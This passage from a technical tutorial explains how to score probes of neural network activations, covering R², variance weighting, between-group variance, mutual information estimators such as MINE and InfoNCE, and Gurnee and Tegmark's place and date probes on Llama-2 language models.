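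The mean absolute error is in the target's own units and gives large errors less weight than the RMSE does. It does not show whether an error is large for that target, since an error of 5 marks may be small for position but very large for velocity. The median absolute error is the middle value when the absolute errors are sorted, so it does not depend on how large the worst errors are. Probe C has a median error of 0 even though it misses one ball by 70 marks.

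Real probes can also have similar R² values but very different median errors. Barenholtz predicted the coordinates of the same places from static vectors of their Wikipedia articles and from the activations of Pythia-2.8B, a language model. With the static vectors, R² was 0.79 for both latitude and longitude, and the median error was 2,448 kilometres. With Pythia, R² was 0.77 for latitude and 0.81 for longitude, and the median error was 1,192 kilometres. The typical prediction from Pythia was much closer, so a minority of large errors must have accounted for more of its total squared error.

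Dividing an error by a reference error removes the units. In their study of layered world models, Zhang and colleagues use a variance-normalised error, which is the mean squared error divided by the target's variance. For a single target this equals 1 − R², so it gives the same information as R² and also depends on the range of the data.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider divided each probe's mean absolute error by that of a shuffled-target control. If the control always predicted the average and the probe's errors were distributed like the target on a smaller scale, this ratio would equal √(1 − R²), so a ratio of 22% would correspond to an R² of 0.95. For two world models that received only one frame at a time, the error for cart and pole velocities was about 130% of the control's. One frame does not show velocity, so an error near 100% would be unsurprising. The excess over 100% may come from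 overfitting, since these probes had hundreds of activation coordinates as inputs and the control had only the five numbers of the true state.

### Averages over several targets

A single average score can hide a complete failure on one target. Suppose position has a variance of 100 and an R² of 0.95, while velocity has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.2. The plain average is (0.95 + 0.2)/2, or 0.58. Weighting each score by its target's variance gives

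(100 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.2) / 101 = 0.94

The weighted average suggests that the probe reads the ball's whole state well, although its typical velocity error is 89% of the standard deviation. The plain average wrongly suggests mediocre performance on both targets. Reporting the two scores separately avoids both mistakes.

Variance weighting also makes the result depend on units. If the camera takes ten frames per second and the experimenter records velocity in marks per second instead of marks per frame, the variance of velocity rises from 1 to 100. The weighted average then falls from 0.94 to 0.58, although no prediction has changed. The scikit-learn function now averages without weights by default, but an older version used variance weights, so the same line of code could have produced either average depending on the version.

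Weighting by variance is reasonable when the targets share a unit and their axes are arbitrary. The weighted R² is one minus the total squared error divided by the total squared distance from the average, and rotating the axes changes neither total. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used it to score a world model's predictions of its own future latents, whose individual coordinates have no physical meaning. They also kept negative scores. Replacing these with zero before averaging would make a model that fails badly on some coordinates look as good on them as one that guesses the average.

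A target that never changes in the test data needs separate treatment, because R² divides by the target's variance, which is zero. By default, scikit-learn substitutes a score of 1 if all the predictions are exactly right and 0 otherwise. A motionless block can therefore lower the average R² across targets even if the probe locates it to within a millimetre.

R² also depends on how the results from different parts of the test data are combined. Hawinkel and colleagues distinguish pooling, which adds up the errors from all parts before calculating one R², from averaging a separate R² for each part. Suppose the ball moves only 10 marks in each film, the films together cover the whole track, and the RMSE is 5 marks. The R² within a film is about −2, while the pooled R² is 0.97. The pooled R² is high because the probe locates the ball well on the track as a whole. The R² within a film is negative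 because the probe follows the ball's movement there less accurately than a constant prediction of the film's average position would.

### Variation between and within groups

A pooled score can also be high because the probe detects which group an example belongs to. Suppose an experimenter films balls at positions 10, 20 and 30 in the morning and at 70, 80 and 90 in the afternoon, under different lighting. A probe that uses only the room's brightness can predict 20 for every morning film and 80 for every afternoon film.

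To calculate how well such a probe can do, write each ball's distance from the overall average as the sum of its distance from its session's average and the session average's distance from the overall average. When these sums are squared and added up over all balls, the products of the two distances cancel, because the distances from a session's average add up to zero within each session. This leaves

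total variation = variation between groups + variation within groups

The six balls' squared distances from the average of 50 add up to 5,800. Each session's average is 30 marks from 50, so differences between the sessions account for 6 × 30², or 5,400, of that total. The remaining 400 comes from differences within the sessions. The between-group share of the total is called η² (eta squared), and here it is 5,400/5,800, or 0.93.

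The group-mean oracle predicts the average of each item's true group. Its R² equals η² exactly if those averages are computed from the items being scored. In practice it uses training averages, as Barenholtz's oracles for countries and centuries do, and its R² is very close to η² when the groups are large.

| Predictor | Predictions for balls at 10, 20, 30, 70, 80, 90 | R² | Within-group correlation |
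|---|---|---|---|
| Group-mean oracle | 20, 20, 20, 80, 80, 80 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Probe E | 30, 20, 10, 90, 80, 70 | 0.72 | −1 |
| Probe F | 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60 | 0.34 | 1 |

To calculate the within-group correlation, the experimenter subtracts each group's average from its targets and from its predictions, then correlates what remains. The oracle's predictions have nothing left after this subtraction, so its score counts as 0. Probe E puts the balls in each session in exactly the wrong order, while probe F gets the order right. Probe E still has more than twice the R² of probe F, because 93% of the variation is between the sessions.

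When η² is high, R² depends little on how accurately a probe predicts differences within groups. Perfectly predicting the positions within each session could add only 0.07 to the oracle's score. In the place and date data that Barenholtz analyses, the share of variance within countries and centuries is even smaller. A probe that scores higher than the oracle must have some information about positions within groups, unless the oracle's training averages are poor. A lower score doesn't rule out such information. Probe F has it, but loses more by misjudging the groups. η² also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the data. It reaches 1 when every item is its own group, so a high value is informative only if the groups correspond to something the network could plausibly represent instead of the target.

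A low within-group correlation is weaker evidence of missing detail than it seems, because a narrow range of positions lowers the correlation. Suppose the probe's prediction is the true position plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 5 marks. The correlation is 0.99 over the whole track but only 0.50 within stretches of 10 marks. The probe is equally precise everywhere, but an experimenter comparing the two correlations might conclude that it reads the general area well and the exact position badly. Comparing the error in marks with the spread of positions within a group shows whether the correlation could have been high.

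### Why predictions shrink towards the mean

Least squares produces predictions that vary less than the true values unless the fit is perfect. Let ŷ be the best possible prediction from the activation and e = y − ŷ its error. The error cannot be correlated with ŷ, since otherwise adjusting ŷ would improve it. It follows that var(y) = var(ŷ) + var(e), and therefore that R² = var(ŷ)/var(y). The covariance of ŷ and y is also equal to var(ŷ). The slope of the straight line that best fits predictions against true values is then

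cov(ŷ, y) / var(y) = var(ŷ) / var(y) = R²

If R² is 0.6 and the average position is 50, the line gives an average prediction of 74 for balls at 90 and 26 for balls at 10. These average predictions are 48 marks apart, although the balls are 80 marks apart.

A map decoded from activations will be compressed for the same reason. If a probe for city locations has an R² of 0.9 for latitude and 0.6 for longitude, the decoded map shrinks by about 10% from north to south and 40% from east to west. The same shrinkage would occur if the activations encoded every longitude at the correct scale with some added noise, so it doesn't show that the network represents the world as too narrow. Showing that the network distorts the map would require compression beyond what R² predicts, or a comparison of distances between the activations themselves.

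Dividing the centred predictions by R² restores the map's scale but makes the predictions less accurate. If the original predictions have an R² of 0.6, the stretched ones have an R² of only 0.33, because stretching also magnifies the errors. The correlation with the true values stays the same. A researcher who stretches a map for display should therefore calculate the scores from the original predictions.

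A ridge penalty compresses the predictions further. In the four-film example with λ = 4, the balls at 20, 40, 60 and 80 had predictions of 32, 36, 64 and 68. R² is 0.84, but the slope of prediction on truth is only 0.68. The experimenter can detect this excess shrinkage by regressing truth on prediction in held-out data. For the best predictor, balls predicted at 74 are at 74 on average, so this slope is 1. In the example it is 1.31, which means that the predictions are too close to the average. A slope below 1 means that they are too spread out, usually because of overfitting. Tipton describes this calibration slope as the factor by which fitted coefficients must shrink to predict new cases without systematic error.

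### The ceiling under partial observation

Partial observation also limits R². In the gate example, the hidden ball is equally likely to be at 20 or 80, so its position has a variance of 900 even for someone who knows every frame and the rules of motion. If 30% of the test films end this way, the rest show the ball clearly, and positions have a variance of 900 overall, the average remaining variance is 0.3 × 900 = 270. That is 30% of the total, which limits the expected R² to about 0.7.

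Let m be the mean of the belief given the full history of observations, and let g be the probe's prediction. The network computes its activation from the history, so g depends only on the history too. The squared error then splits into two parts:

average of (y − g)² = average variance of the belief + average of (m − g)²

The cross term vanishes because, for any given history, m and g are fixed and y equals m on average. The second part is never negative, so the probe's mean squared error is at least 270, and

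R² ≤ 1 − 270/900 = 0.7

The R² limit of 0.7 applies to both linear and nonlinear probes at every layer, even if the network is perfect. The corresponding limit on the correlation is √0.7, or about 0.84.

A score clearly above the ceiling suggests a mistake. The test films may have leaked into the training set, or the network may have received more information than the experimenter assumed. For example, a video encoder that processes a whole clip at once can use frames from after the ball reappears, so the ceiling must account for those frames. In a simulation, the experimenter can estimate the ceiling by generating many launches, keeping those that match the observed frames, and measuring how much the ball's position varies among them. Without a simulator, she can train a large network to predict position directly from the films. Its held-out R² probably underestimates the ceiling, since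 a better network might score higher.

Scoring the probe against m instead of the true position removes the unavoidable error. The variance of m is the part that the history does explain, 630 in this example. Substituting this into the equation above gives

R² against the true state = ceiling × R² against the belief's mean

A probe with an R² of 0.63 against the true positions therefore has an R² of 0.9 against the belief's mean. The first score measures how well someone could locate the ball by reading the activation, which matters if a robot has to catch it, while the second measures how well the probe recovers the ball's expected position based on the observations.

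The experimenter can also fit the probe to m instead of the true positions. The two targets differ only by noise that no activation can predict, so removing it makes the weights more accurate when data is limited. With unlimited data, both targets would give the same weights.

Even a perfect score against the mean m does not show that the layer encodes the belief. The mean is 50 when the ball is certainly at 50, and also when it is equally likely to be at 20 or 80. A layer could encode the right mean in both cases without distinguishing between them.

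## Mutual information as an alternative measure

Suppose that half of the hidden balls are at mark 50, and the other half are equally likely to be at 20 or 80. If a layer encodes only which of these two cases applies, the best guess is 50 for every ball, so no probe can have an expected R² above zero. But the layer still reduces the uncertainty about the ball's position. Without it, the uncertainty is 1.5 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With it, the uncertainty is zero for half of the balls and one bit for the rest, an average of 0.5 bits. The difference of 1 bit is the mutual information between the layer and the position.

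For continuous variables, such as an activation h and a position y, the definition is

I(h; y) = ∫∫ p(h, y) ln [p(h, y) / (p(h) p(y))] dh dy

Here p(h, y) is the joint probability density, and p(h) p(y) is what it would be if the activation and the position were independent. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Equivalently, I(h; y) = H(y) − H(y|h), where the entropy H(y) measures the uncertainty about the position and H(y|h) measures the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known.

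Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent, so it detects every kind of dependence. A linear probe for speed can score an R² of zero on a layer that encodes horizontal and vertical velocity perfectly, but the mutual information between that layer and speed is large. Mutual information also stays the same under any invertible recoding of either variable, such as encoding position around most of a circle instead of along a line, or recording the logarithm of a city's population instead of the population itself.

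### Information and ease of reading

Because of this invariance, mutual information cannot show whether a value is easy to read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. The messages are still useless to a reader who can't decrypt them.

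Alain and Bengio pointed out that mutual information also can't rise from one layer to the next, even when probe scores do. Nor can it distinguish a trained network from an untrained one if neither loses information. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes this case for networks whose nonlinear functions are continuous and strictly increasing. If the inputs come from a discrete set, the mutual information between the input and any layer is the same whatever the weights, because the network can preserve differences between inputs as arbitrarily small differences between activations. A network with random weights then has exactly as much information about the ball as a trained one, even if a linear probe works on only one of them.

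### Infinite values

Mutual information is infinite if the activation determines the ball's position exactly. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves this for continuous variables when one is a continuous function of the other, by dividing their ranges into ever finer intervals. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of n equal stretches of track, learning which stretch it is in provides ln n nats, which is 2.3 nats for 10 stretches, 4.6 for 100 and 6.9 for 1,000. An exact encoding identifies the stretch however large n is, so the mutual information has no upper limit.

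Any finite estimate of mutual information for such a layer depends on the estimator's resolution. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that estimates of the mutual information between a network's input and its layers often describe the geometry of the activations as measured by the chosen estimator.

Adding noise makes the mutual information finite, but its value then depends on the amount of noise. If a perfectly encoded position is blurred with normally distributed noise, the mutual information is about 3.2 nats when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 mark and about 5.5 nats when it is 0.1 marks. Adding noise to the activations also removes the invariance, because multiplying the activations by 10 beforehand makes the same noise relatively smaller.

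### Nearest-neighbour estimates

An experimenter doesn't know the densities in the definition and has to estimate mutual information from samples. The simplest estimator divides each activation and position coordinate into bins and counts the films in each combination of bins. With ten bins per coordinate, 512 activation coordinates and one position coordinate would give 10⁵¹³ combinations, nearly all of them empty.

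Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, use distances between samples instead. Their method defines the distance between two films as the larger of their distance in activation and their distance in position. For each film, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other film. It then counts the films that are closer than this in activation alone, n_h, and in position alone, n_y. For N films, the estimate is

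I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_h + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With 8,000 films and k = 3, if a typical film has 99 others nearby in activation and 199 nearby in position, we would expect about 99 × 199/8,000, or 2.5, to be nearby in both by chance. That is close to the number the method found, so the estimate is only 0.01 nats. If the counts are only 9 and 19, we would expect almost none to be nearby in both by chance, and the estimate is 4.7 nats.

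This estimator cannot return a value above ψ(N) − ψ(k), because at least k − 1 films are closer in both activation and position, so neither count can be smaller than k − 1. With 8,000 films and k = 3, the maximum is 8.1 nats, even if the true value is infinite.

Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimates averaged zero for independent variables in every case they simulated, but they had no proof that this always holds. For dependent variables, the method is biased because it treats the density as constant within each neighbourhood. This is a poor approximation in high dimensions, where even the nearest neighbours are far away. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) warns that traditional estimators often fail beyond about ten dimensions in total.

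*When Does Text Inform?* (Andrews and Mengaldo, 2026) gives a looser limit of √(N/2) dimensions for N films. That allows 63 dimensions for 8,000 films, and 512 activation coordinates would require more than half a million films. Projecting the activations onto a few principal components reduces the number of dimensions but may discard the ball's position. Rescaling one activation coordinate can also change the estimate, because it changes which films are neighbours, even though the true mutual information stays the same.

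### Neural estimates and the ln N limit

MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimator), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a second network to distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones. This network, the critic, takes an activation and a position and outputs one number, T. For any critic, the Donsker-Varadhan bound gives

I(h; y) ≥ average of T over true pairs − ln(average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs)

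Training adjusts the critic to maximize the right-hand side. The best critic outputs ln [p(h, y)/(p(h) p(y))]. The first average is then the mutual information, and the second average is 1, so its logarithm is 0.

The bound holds for exact averages, but a finite sample can miss rare events that dominate the average of eᵀ. Suppose the activation and the target each identify one of a million equally likely states, so the true mutual information is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. A shuffled pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so 8,000 shuffled pairs will probably include no match. In that case, a critic that outputs 100 for matching pairs and 0 for all others gives an estimate of 100 nats. With exact averages, the rare matches would lower the estimate to 13.8 nats.

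*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method can avoid this kind of problem without assumptions about the data. If a method's result is at or below the true information with a probability of at least 99% for every possible distribution, then its result from N samples, where N is at least 50, will be no larger than 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%. This limit is 23 nats for 8,000 films, and certifying 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ films. The theorem contradicts a more optimistic claim in the paper that introduced MINE, and McAllester and Stratos trace the discrepancy to an error in that claim's proof.

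The limit should rarely matter for a single position, since locating the ball to within about a mark takes only a few nats. It matters more for an entire image or a state with many variables. An estimate above the limit may still be correct, but the samples alone cannot guarantee that it is.

InfoNCE, another neural estimator, has a lower ceiling. Its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 4.9 nats for the batches of 128 that Abdelaleem and colleagues used. They argue that neural estimates can be reliable if a few underlying variables account for the dependence. A dependence between an activation and one position may well meet this condition. They obtained reliable results on artificial data with 500 dimensions and as few as 256 samples. Their protocol stops training early, repeats the estimate on subsets of the data, extrapolates to correct for bias, and reports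 a confidence interval. But when they passed the variables through fixed networks with random weights, every estimator they tested gave values that were too low, even with unlimited data. They attribute this to the networks making some values hard to tell apart, which may also happen in the layers that researchers probe.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate when the dependence is weak. Andrews and Mengaldo compared six measures on artificial data in which short texts described the next movement of a signal correctly, incorrectly or not at all. All six ranked the correct texts as the most informative. On seven real data sets, where the texts added little, MINE's estimates fell to around zero or below and InfoNCE's were inflated. The nearest-neighbour method gave negative values for the information that the texts added to the signal's own history. The true value is never negative, but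 the method's estimate could be because it was the difference between two estimates with different biases.

Andrews and Mengaldo therefore recommend comparing each estimate with one from shuffled data, using the same estimator, so that some of the bias cancels. In their experiments, shuffling the texts reduced the MINE and InfoNCE estimates by about 80% for correct texts but only about 30% for incorrect ones. Random shuffling should leave almost no information, so much of what remained was probably estimation error. They did not test probes, but estimates for a weakly encoded velocity would have the same problem.

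### A lower bound from R²

An ordinary regression probe can also provide a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations h and the variable y, which is I(h; y) = H(y) − H(y|h). Subtracting the probe's prediction from y does not change the uncertainty that remains once h is known, so H(y|h) is at most the entropy of the probe's error. A Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance, ½ ln(2πe × variance), so the entropy of the error is at most ½ ln(2πe × MSE), where MSE is the probe's mean squared error. Therefore I(h; y) ≥ H(y) − ½ ln(2πe × MSE).

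If the target is normally distributed, H(y) is exactly ½ ln(2πe × var(y)). Subtracting gives

I(h; y) ≥ ½ ln(var(y)/MSE) = −½ ln(1 − R²)

Only this last step requires the target to be Gaussian. The activations and the errors can have any distribution. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (Bowsher and Voliotis, 2014) proves the corresponding result for the squared correlation, which also requires only one of the two variables to be Gaussian.

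For a target spread evenly over a range, such as the ball's position, H(y) is 0.18 nats lower than for a normal target with the same variance, so the guaranteed information is lower by the same amount.

| R² | Guarantee for a normal target | Guarantee for an evenly spread target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 nats | 0.17 nats |
| 0.9 | 1.15 nats | 0.97 nats |
| 0.99 | 2.30 nats | 2.13 nats |
| 0.999 | 3.45 nats | 3.28 nats |

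These guarantees require the R² that the probe would achieve on unlimited new data, so estimating R² from a small test set introduces sampling error into the bound. They also work in only one direction, since a low R² does not imply low information, as the hidden balls at 20, 50 and 80 show.

Foster and Grassberger (2010), in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*, corrected a claim by Kraskov and colleagues that the Gaussian formula gives a lower bound for every distribution. For example, when both variables are uniformly distributed, a correlation of 0.972 guarantees at least 1.34 nats of mutual information, while the Gaussian formula gives 1.45.

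The discrepancy can be much worse when a few extreme values account for most of the variance. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 balls are near mark 10, with a standard deviation of 0.25 marks, and the remaining one is near mark 90. If a layer encodes only which of the two marks a ball is near, a probe can still reach an R² of 0.99. The Gaussian formula then gives 2.30 nats, but the layer contains only 0.008 nats of information about position, because almost every ball is near mark 10.

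The experimenter can avoid this problem by transforming a continuous target to a normal distribution before fitting the probe. The transformation replaces each value with the normal value of the same rank. It is invertible, so the mutual information stays the same, and the Gaussian bound applies to the new R² because the transformed target is normal.

### V-information

Xu and colleagues define a measure that depends on how easy a target is to read. The experimenter first chooses a family V of allowed predictors, each of which outputs a probability distribution for the target. The score of a predictor is the average of −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability or density it gives to the true value. V-information is the best score possible without the activation minus the best score possible with it:

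I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y|h)

Every family must allow its predictors to ignore the activation, which ensures that V-information is never negative. If V contains all possible predictors, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, V-information can increase with depth, as probe scores do. For example, decrypting a message increases the V-information for readers who cannot break the code.

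A family of linear probes leads back to R². Suppose that each predictor outputs a normal distribution with a variance of ½, centred on a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. For a prediction ŷ, −ln p(y) is then (y − ŷ)² plus a constant. The best score without the activation is the target's variance plus that constant, and the best score with it is the probe's mean squared error plus the same constant. Subtracting gives

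I_V(h → y) = var(y) − MSE = R² × var(y)

For several targets, R² × var(y) becomes the variance-weighted R² multiplied by the sum of the targets' variances. This product depends on the targets' units because the predictors' variance is fixed. With that variance at ½, an R² of 0.9 gives 750 nats if the experimenter records the track in marks and 100 times as much if she uses millimetres. Neither number is a lower bound on mutual information.

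If the linear Gaussian family can also adjust its variance, the best variance is the mean squared error, and the V-information is −½ ln(1 − R²) for any target distribution. However, this expression is guaranteed to be a lower bound on mutual information only under conditions such as a normal target.

A binned probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information without the normality condition. If the balls are spread evenly over K bins, the uncertainty about a ball's bin without the activation is exactly ln K. Subtracting the probe's held-out cross-entropy from ln K gives the bound, which on average is no larger than the true mutual information. In the example of the gate behind the screen, the bound is ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

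V-information is also easier to estimate when the family is simple. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear Gaussian predictors with bounded inputs, targets and weights, the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The guarantee is loose at ordinary sample sizes. If all the bounds are 1, the error with 8,000 films is guaranteed to be below 0.39 nats with 95% confidence, but the V-information for a single target cannot exceed 0.5 nats. Andrews and Mengaldo had good practical results with a version based on the improvement in R² from ridge regression, and recommend it and another linear method as defaults.

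### Beliefs in recurrent agents

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, used MINE to test whether networks that learn to act also come to encode the belief. They trained recurrent networks, which update an activation called the hidden state after every observation. The networks used Q-learning to predict the total future reward for each possible action, with later rewards counting for less, and the agent usually took the action with the highest prediction. The training objective did not include the belief. The study compared five types of recurrent unit, including the widely used LSTM and GRU, with four training runs for each.

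In the T-Maze, an agent walks down a corridor of 50 or 100 steps and turns up or down at the end. Only the first observation shows which way the treasure is, so the agent has to remember it. In a harder version, 30% of moves go in a random direction. In the Mountain Hike, the agent tries to reach a summit on a two-dimensional map but observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. In the Varying Mountain Hike, it also doesn't know which way it is facing at the start.

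The researchers computed the T-Maze beliefs exactly with Bayes' rule. At each step, they updated every state's probability according to the rules of movement, multiplied it by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This is intractable for the continuous positions of the Mountain Hike, so they approximated the belief with a set of sampled states called particles. They moved each particle at random according to the rules, weighted it by the probability of the new altitude reading in that state, and drew the next set in proportion to the weights. The MINE critic received the hidden state and either the exact belief or the particles, which it combined regardless of their order. It had two hidden layers of 256 units and trained on 10,000 samples.

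The estimated mutual information generally rose during training. In the 50-step T-Maze, it reached about 6.5 bits for the best agents. The maximum is log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits, because an optimal agent visits 102 states equally often and can always tell which one it is in. In the 100-step maze, the estimate reached about 7.0 bits out of a possible 7.66. These known maxima make the T-Maze results more trustworthy than most neural estimates.

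No network with less than 5 bits achieved the highest possible return (total reward) in either maze. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that optimal behaviour requires a minimum amount of information. But an agent could act optimally in these two mazes with little more than one bit, by remembering the first observation and walking right until it sees the junction. The successful networks probably had more because they were trained to predict future reward, which they can't do accurately without knowing how far away the treasure is. This distance accounts for most of the 6.67 bits.

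Agents with more information about the belief also tended to earn more:

| Environment | Linear correlation of information and return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These correlations combine measurements from different stages of training, and both quantities rise during training, so the correlations do not show that information about the belief causes better performance. The agent's behaviour also affects the measurement. An agent that keeps bumping into a wall near the start visits few states, so its hidden state has less to encode. To address this second problem, the researchers also tested the GRU on histories generated by entirely random actions, whose distribution doesn't change as the agent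 learns. The mutual information still rose during training, although it was lower than on histories from the agent's own policy.

The MINE estimates may have risen during training without the hidden states gaining any information about the belief. An untrained recurrent network could, in principle, preserve its entire history in tiny differences between hidden states, which would be enough to compute the belief. A critic of limited size, trained on 10,000 samples, would miss most of this information. The estimates are therefore best understood as showing that training made the belief easier for a small network to extract.

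Lambrechts and colleagues also added one or four random-walk variables that had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the hidden states generally gained information about the belief over the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones. In the T-Maze, these changes continued long after the GRU agent had reached the best possible return. With four irrelevant variables, the GRU still had more information about them than about the maze, because four random walks have far more uncertainty. The direction of change is therefore more informative than the totals. The BRC, another type of unit, was an exception in the T-Maze. Its information about irrelevant variables did not fall even when there was only one, and with four it gained no information about the maze and achieved a low return.

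## Place and date probes on language models

Most work on place and date probes builds on Gurnee and Tegmark's October 2023 experiment. They compiled six data sets of names with known locations or dates. They ran every name through three Llama-2 language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion. They fitted a separate ridge probe at each layer to the activations at the last token of each name. Newer language models have far surpassed both families, so the probe scores reflect the technology of 2023.

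The table gives R² on held-out names for Llama-2-70B, at a layer 60% of the way through the network.

| Data set | Names | Target | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
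| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The MLP gained at most 0.015 over the linear probe and did worse on three of the six data sets, so a weighted sum recovers nearly everything either probe could find. The linear probe's typical error is about 30% of the targets' standard deviation for world places and about 80% for New York, although the error there is much smaller in kilometres because the city is only a few dozen kilometres across. Gurnee and Tegmark expected the low New York score because most of the schools, churches and bridges in that data set are obscure.

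Scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. They were also higher in larger models. From the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to the 70-billion one, R² rose from 0.219 to 0.359 for New York and from 0.564 to 0.746 for headlines. The Llama-2 models did far better than the Pythia models, and size cannot explain all of this gap, since the largest Pythia model is almost as big as the smallest Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the rest is due to the amount of training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia.

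Some place names reveal part of the location. About a quarter of the world place names included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed the order to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of the state. But a language model combines information from earlier tokens, so the activation at "County" can still indicate Iowa. A probe can therefore get the approximate location right even if the model has learned nothing about the county itself.

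### Proximity error

Proximity error is Gurnee and Tegmark's alternative to kilometres for individual places, designed for data in which some places are much closer together than others. If yᵢ is the true location of place i and ŷᵢ is its predicted location, the proximity error of place i is the share of places j for which

distance(ŷⱼ, yᵢ) < distance(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

Suppose the data contain 10,000 places and the probe misses both Boston and a Siberian town by 300 kilometres. If 400 other predictions are within 300 kilometres of Boston, Boston's proximity error is 0.04. If only 5 are that close to the Siberian town, the town's proximity error is 0.0005. Random predictions have an average proximity error of 0.5, because the correct place's prediction is equally likely to have any rank by distance.

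Proximity error depends on which places are in the data. Gurnee and Tegmark drew the world places from English Wikipedia, which favours English-speaking countries, and noticed an unusually large number of British railway stations. An error of a given distance therefore raises proximity error more in Britain than in a country with few entries. Proximity error also has to be read alongside R², because a probe that predicted the same point for every place would have a proximity error of 0, with no prediction closer to the target than any other.

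### Prompts and principal components

Adding a question before the name, such as one about the place's latitude and longitude, made little or no difference to the scores, and neither did a hint that the place was in New York or the United States. This suggests that the model computes the location when it processes the name, whether or not the prompt includes a question about it. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected. Writing names in capitals also lowered the scores, though less. For headlines, probing a full stop added at the end worked better than probing the last word, perhaps because the model collects information about a sentence there.

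Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to only the largest principal components. As they added components, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than R². They conclude that the model represents space and time explicitly, since about a dozen components were enough to put the names in roughly the right order. They think the probe needs the remaining components to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years.

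Another explanation is that the largest components distinguish broad regions or periods. A probe that can distinguish Europe from South America, and Africa from East Asia, can rank places fairly well by latitude and longitude, even if it cannot locate anything within a continent. The fast rise in Spearman's correlation fits both explanations.

### Holding out countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark worried about a more specific version of this problem, in which the model has only a separate feature for each country. Like the probe that reads ten detectors along the ball's track, a latitude probe could then get the geometry from its training targets.

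Block holdout tests this. Suppose the experimenter removes every French place from the training data. If the model had only separate country features, the feature for France would never be active in training, and the ridge penalty would keep its weight at zero. The probe would then predict the same point for Paris, Lyon and Marseille, somewhere near the middle of the map. Gurnee and Tegmark held out each block in turn and averaged the proximity errors. These are the results for Llama-2-70B:

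| Data set | Block | Error with block in training data | Error with block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error more than doubled on held-out countries but stayed well below the chance level of 0.5. The probe lost about 22% of its advantage over chance when countries were held out, 72% when New York boroughs were held out and 1% when centuries were held out.

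Gurnee and Tegmark's plots show the predictions for held-out countries in the right direction but not in the right place. They take this as weak evidence that the model has learned the relative positions of countries, while the probe memorises how to convert them into absolute positions. They acknowledge that the results do not rule out membership features, because the model could have a hierarchy of features that do not follow national borders. For example, the probe would learn a suitable weight for a Western Europe feature from Spanish and German places, and would then put France in roughly the right area. The model may also have learned such regional features from simple word statistics, a possibility Barenholtz tests with static embeddings.

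Larger models did not do better on held-out countries. The error was 0.170 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.156 for the 13-billion and 0.164 for the 70-billion, although R² on the ordinary split rose from 0.881 to 0.911. Much of the improvement with size may therefore come from detail that the probe can use only after being trained on examples from the same country.

The near-perfect result for centuries does not show that the model has a general representation of time. Most held-out centuries have a century on either side in the training data, and people from adjacent centuries have similar names, occupations and associations. A probe can therefore place the fifteenth century between the fourteenth and the sixteenth without such a representation. A harder test would be to train the probe only on people who died before 1500 and test it on people who died later.

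Gurnee and Tegmark also held out all names of one type, such as book titles, to check whether the model encodes dates and places the same way across types. The error stayed at 0.149 for historical figures and rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places. For songs, films and books, it rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The Spearman correlation remained high, so the probe still ordered the held-out works well but shifted their dates. They attribute the shift to the types coming from different periods.

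### Features for states and decades

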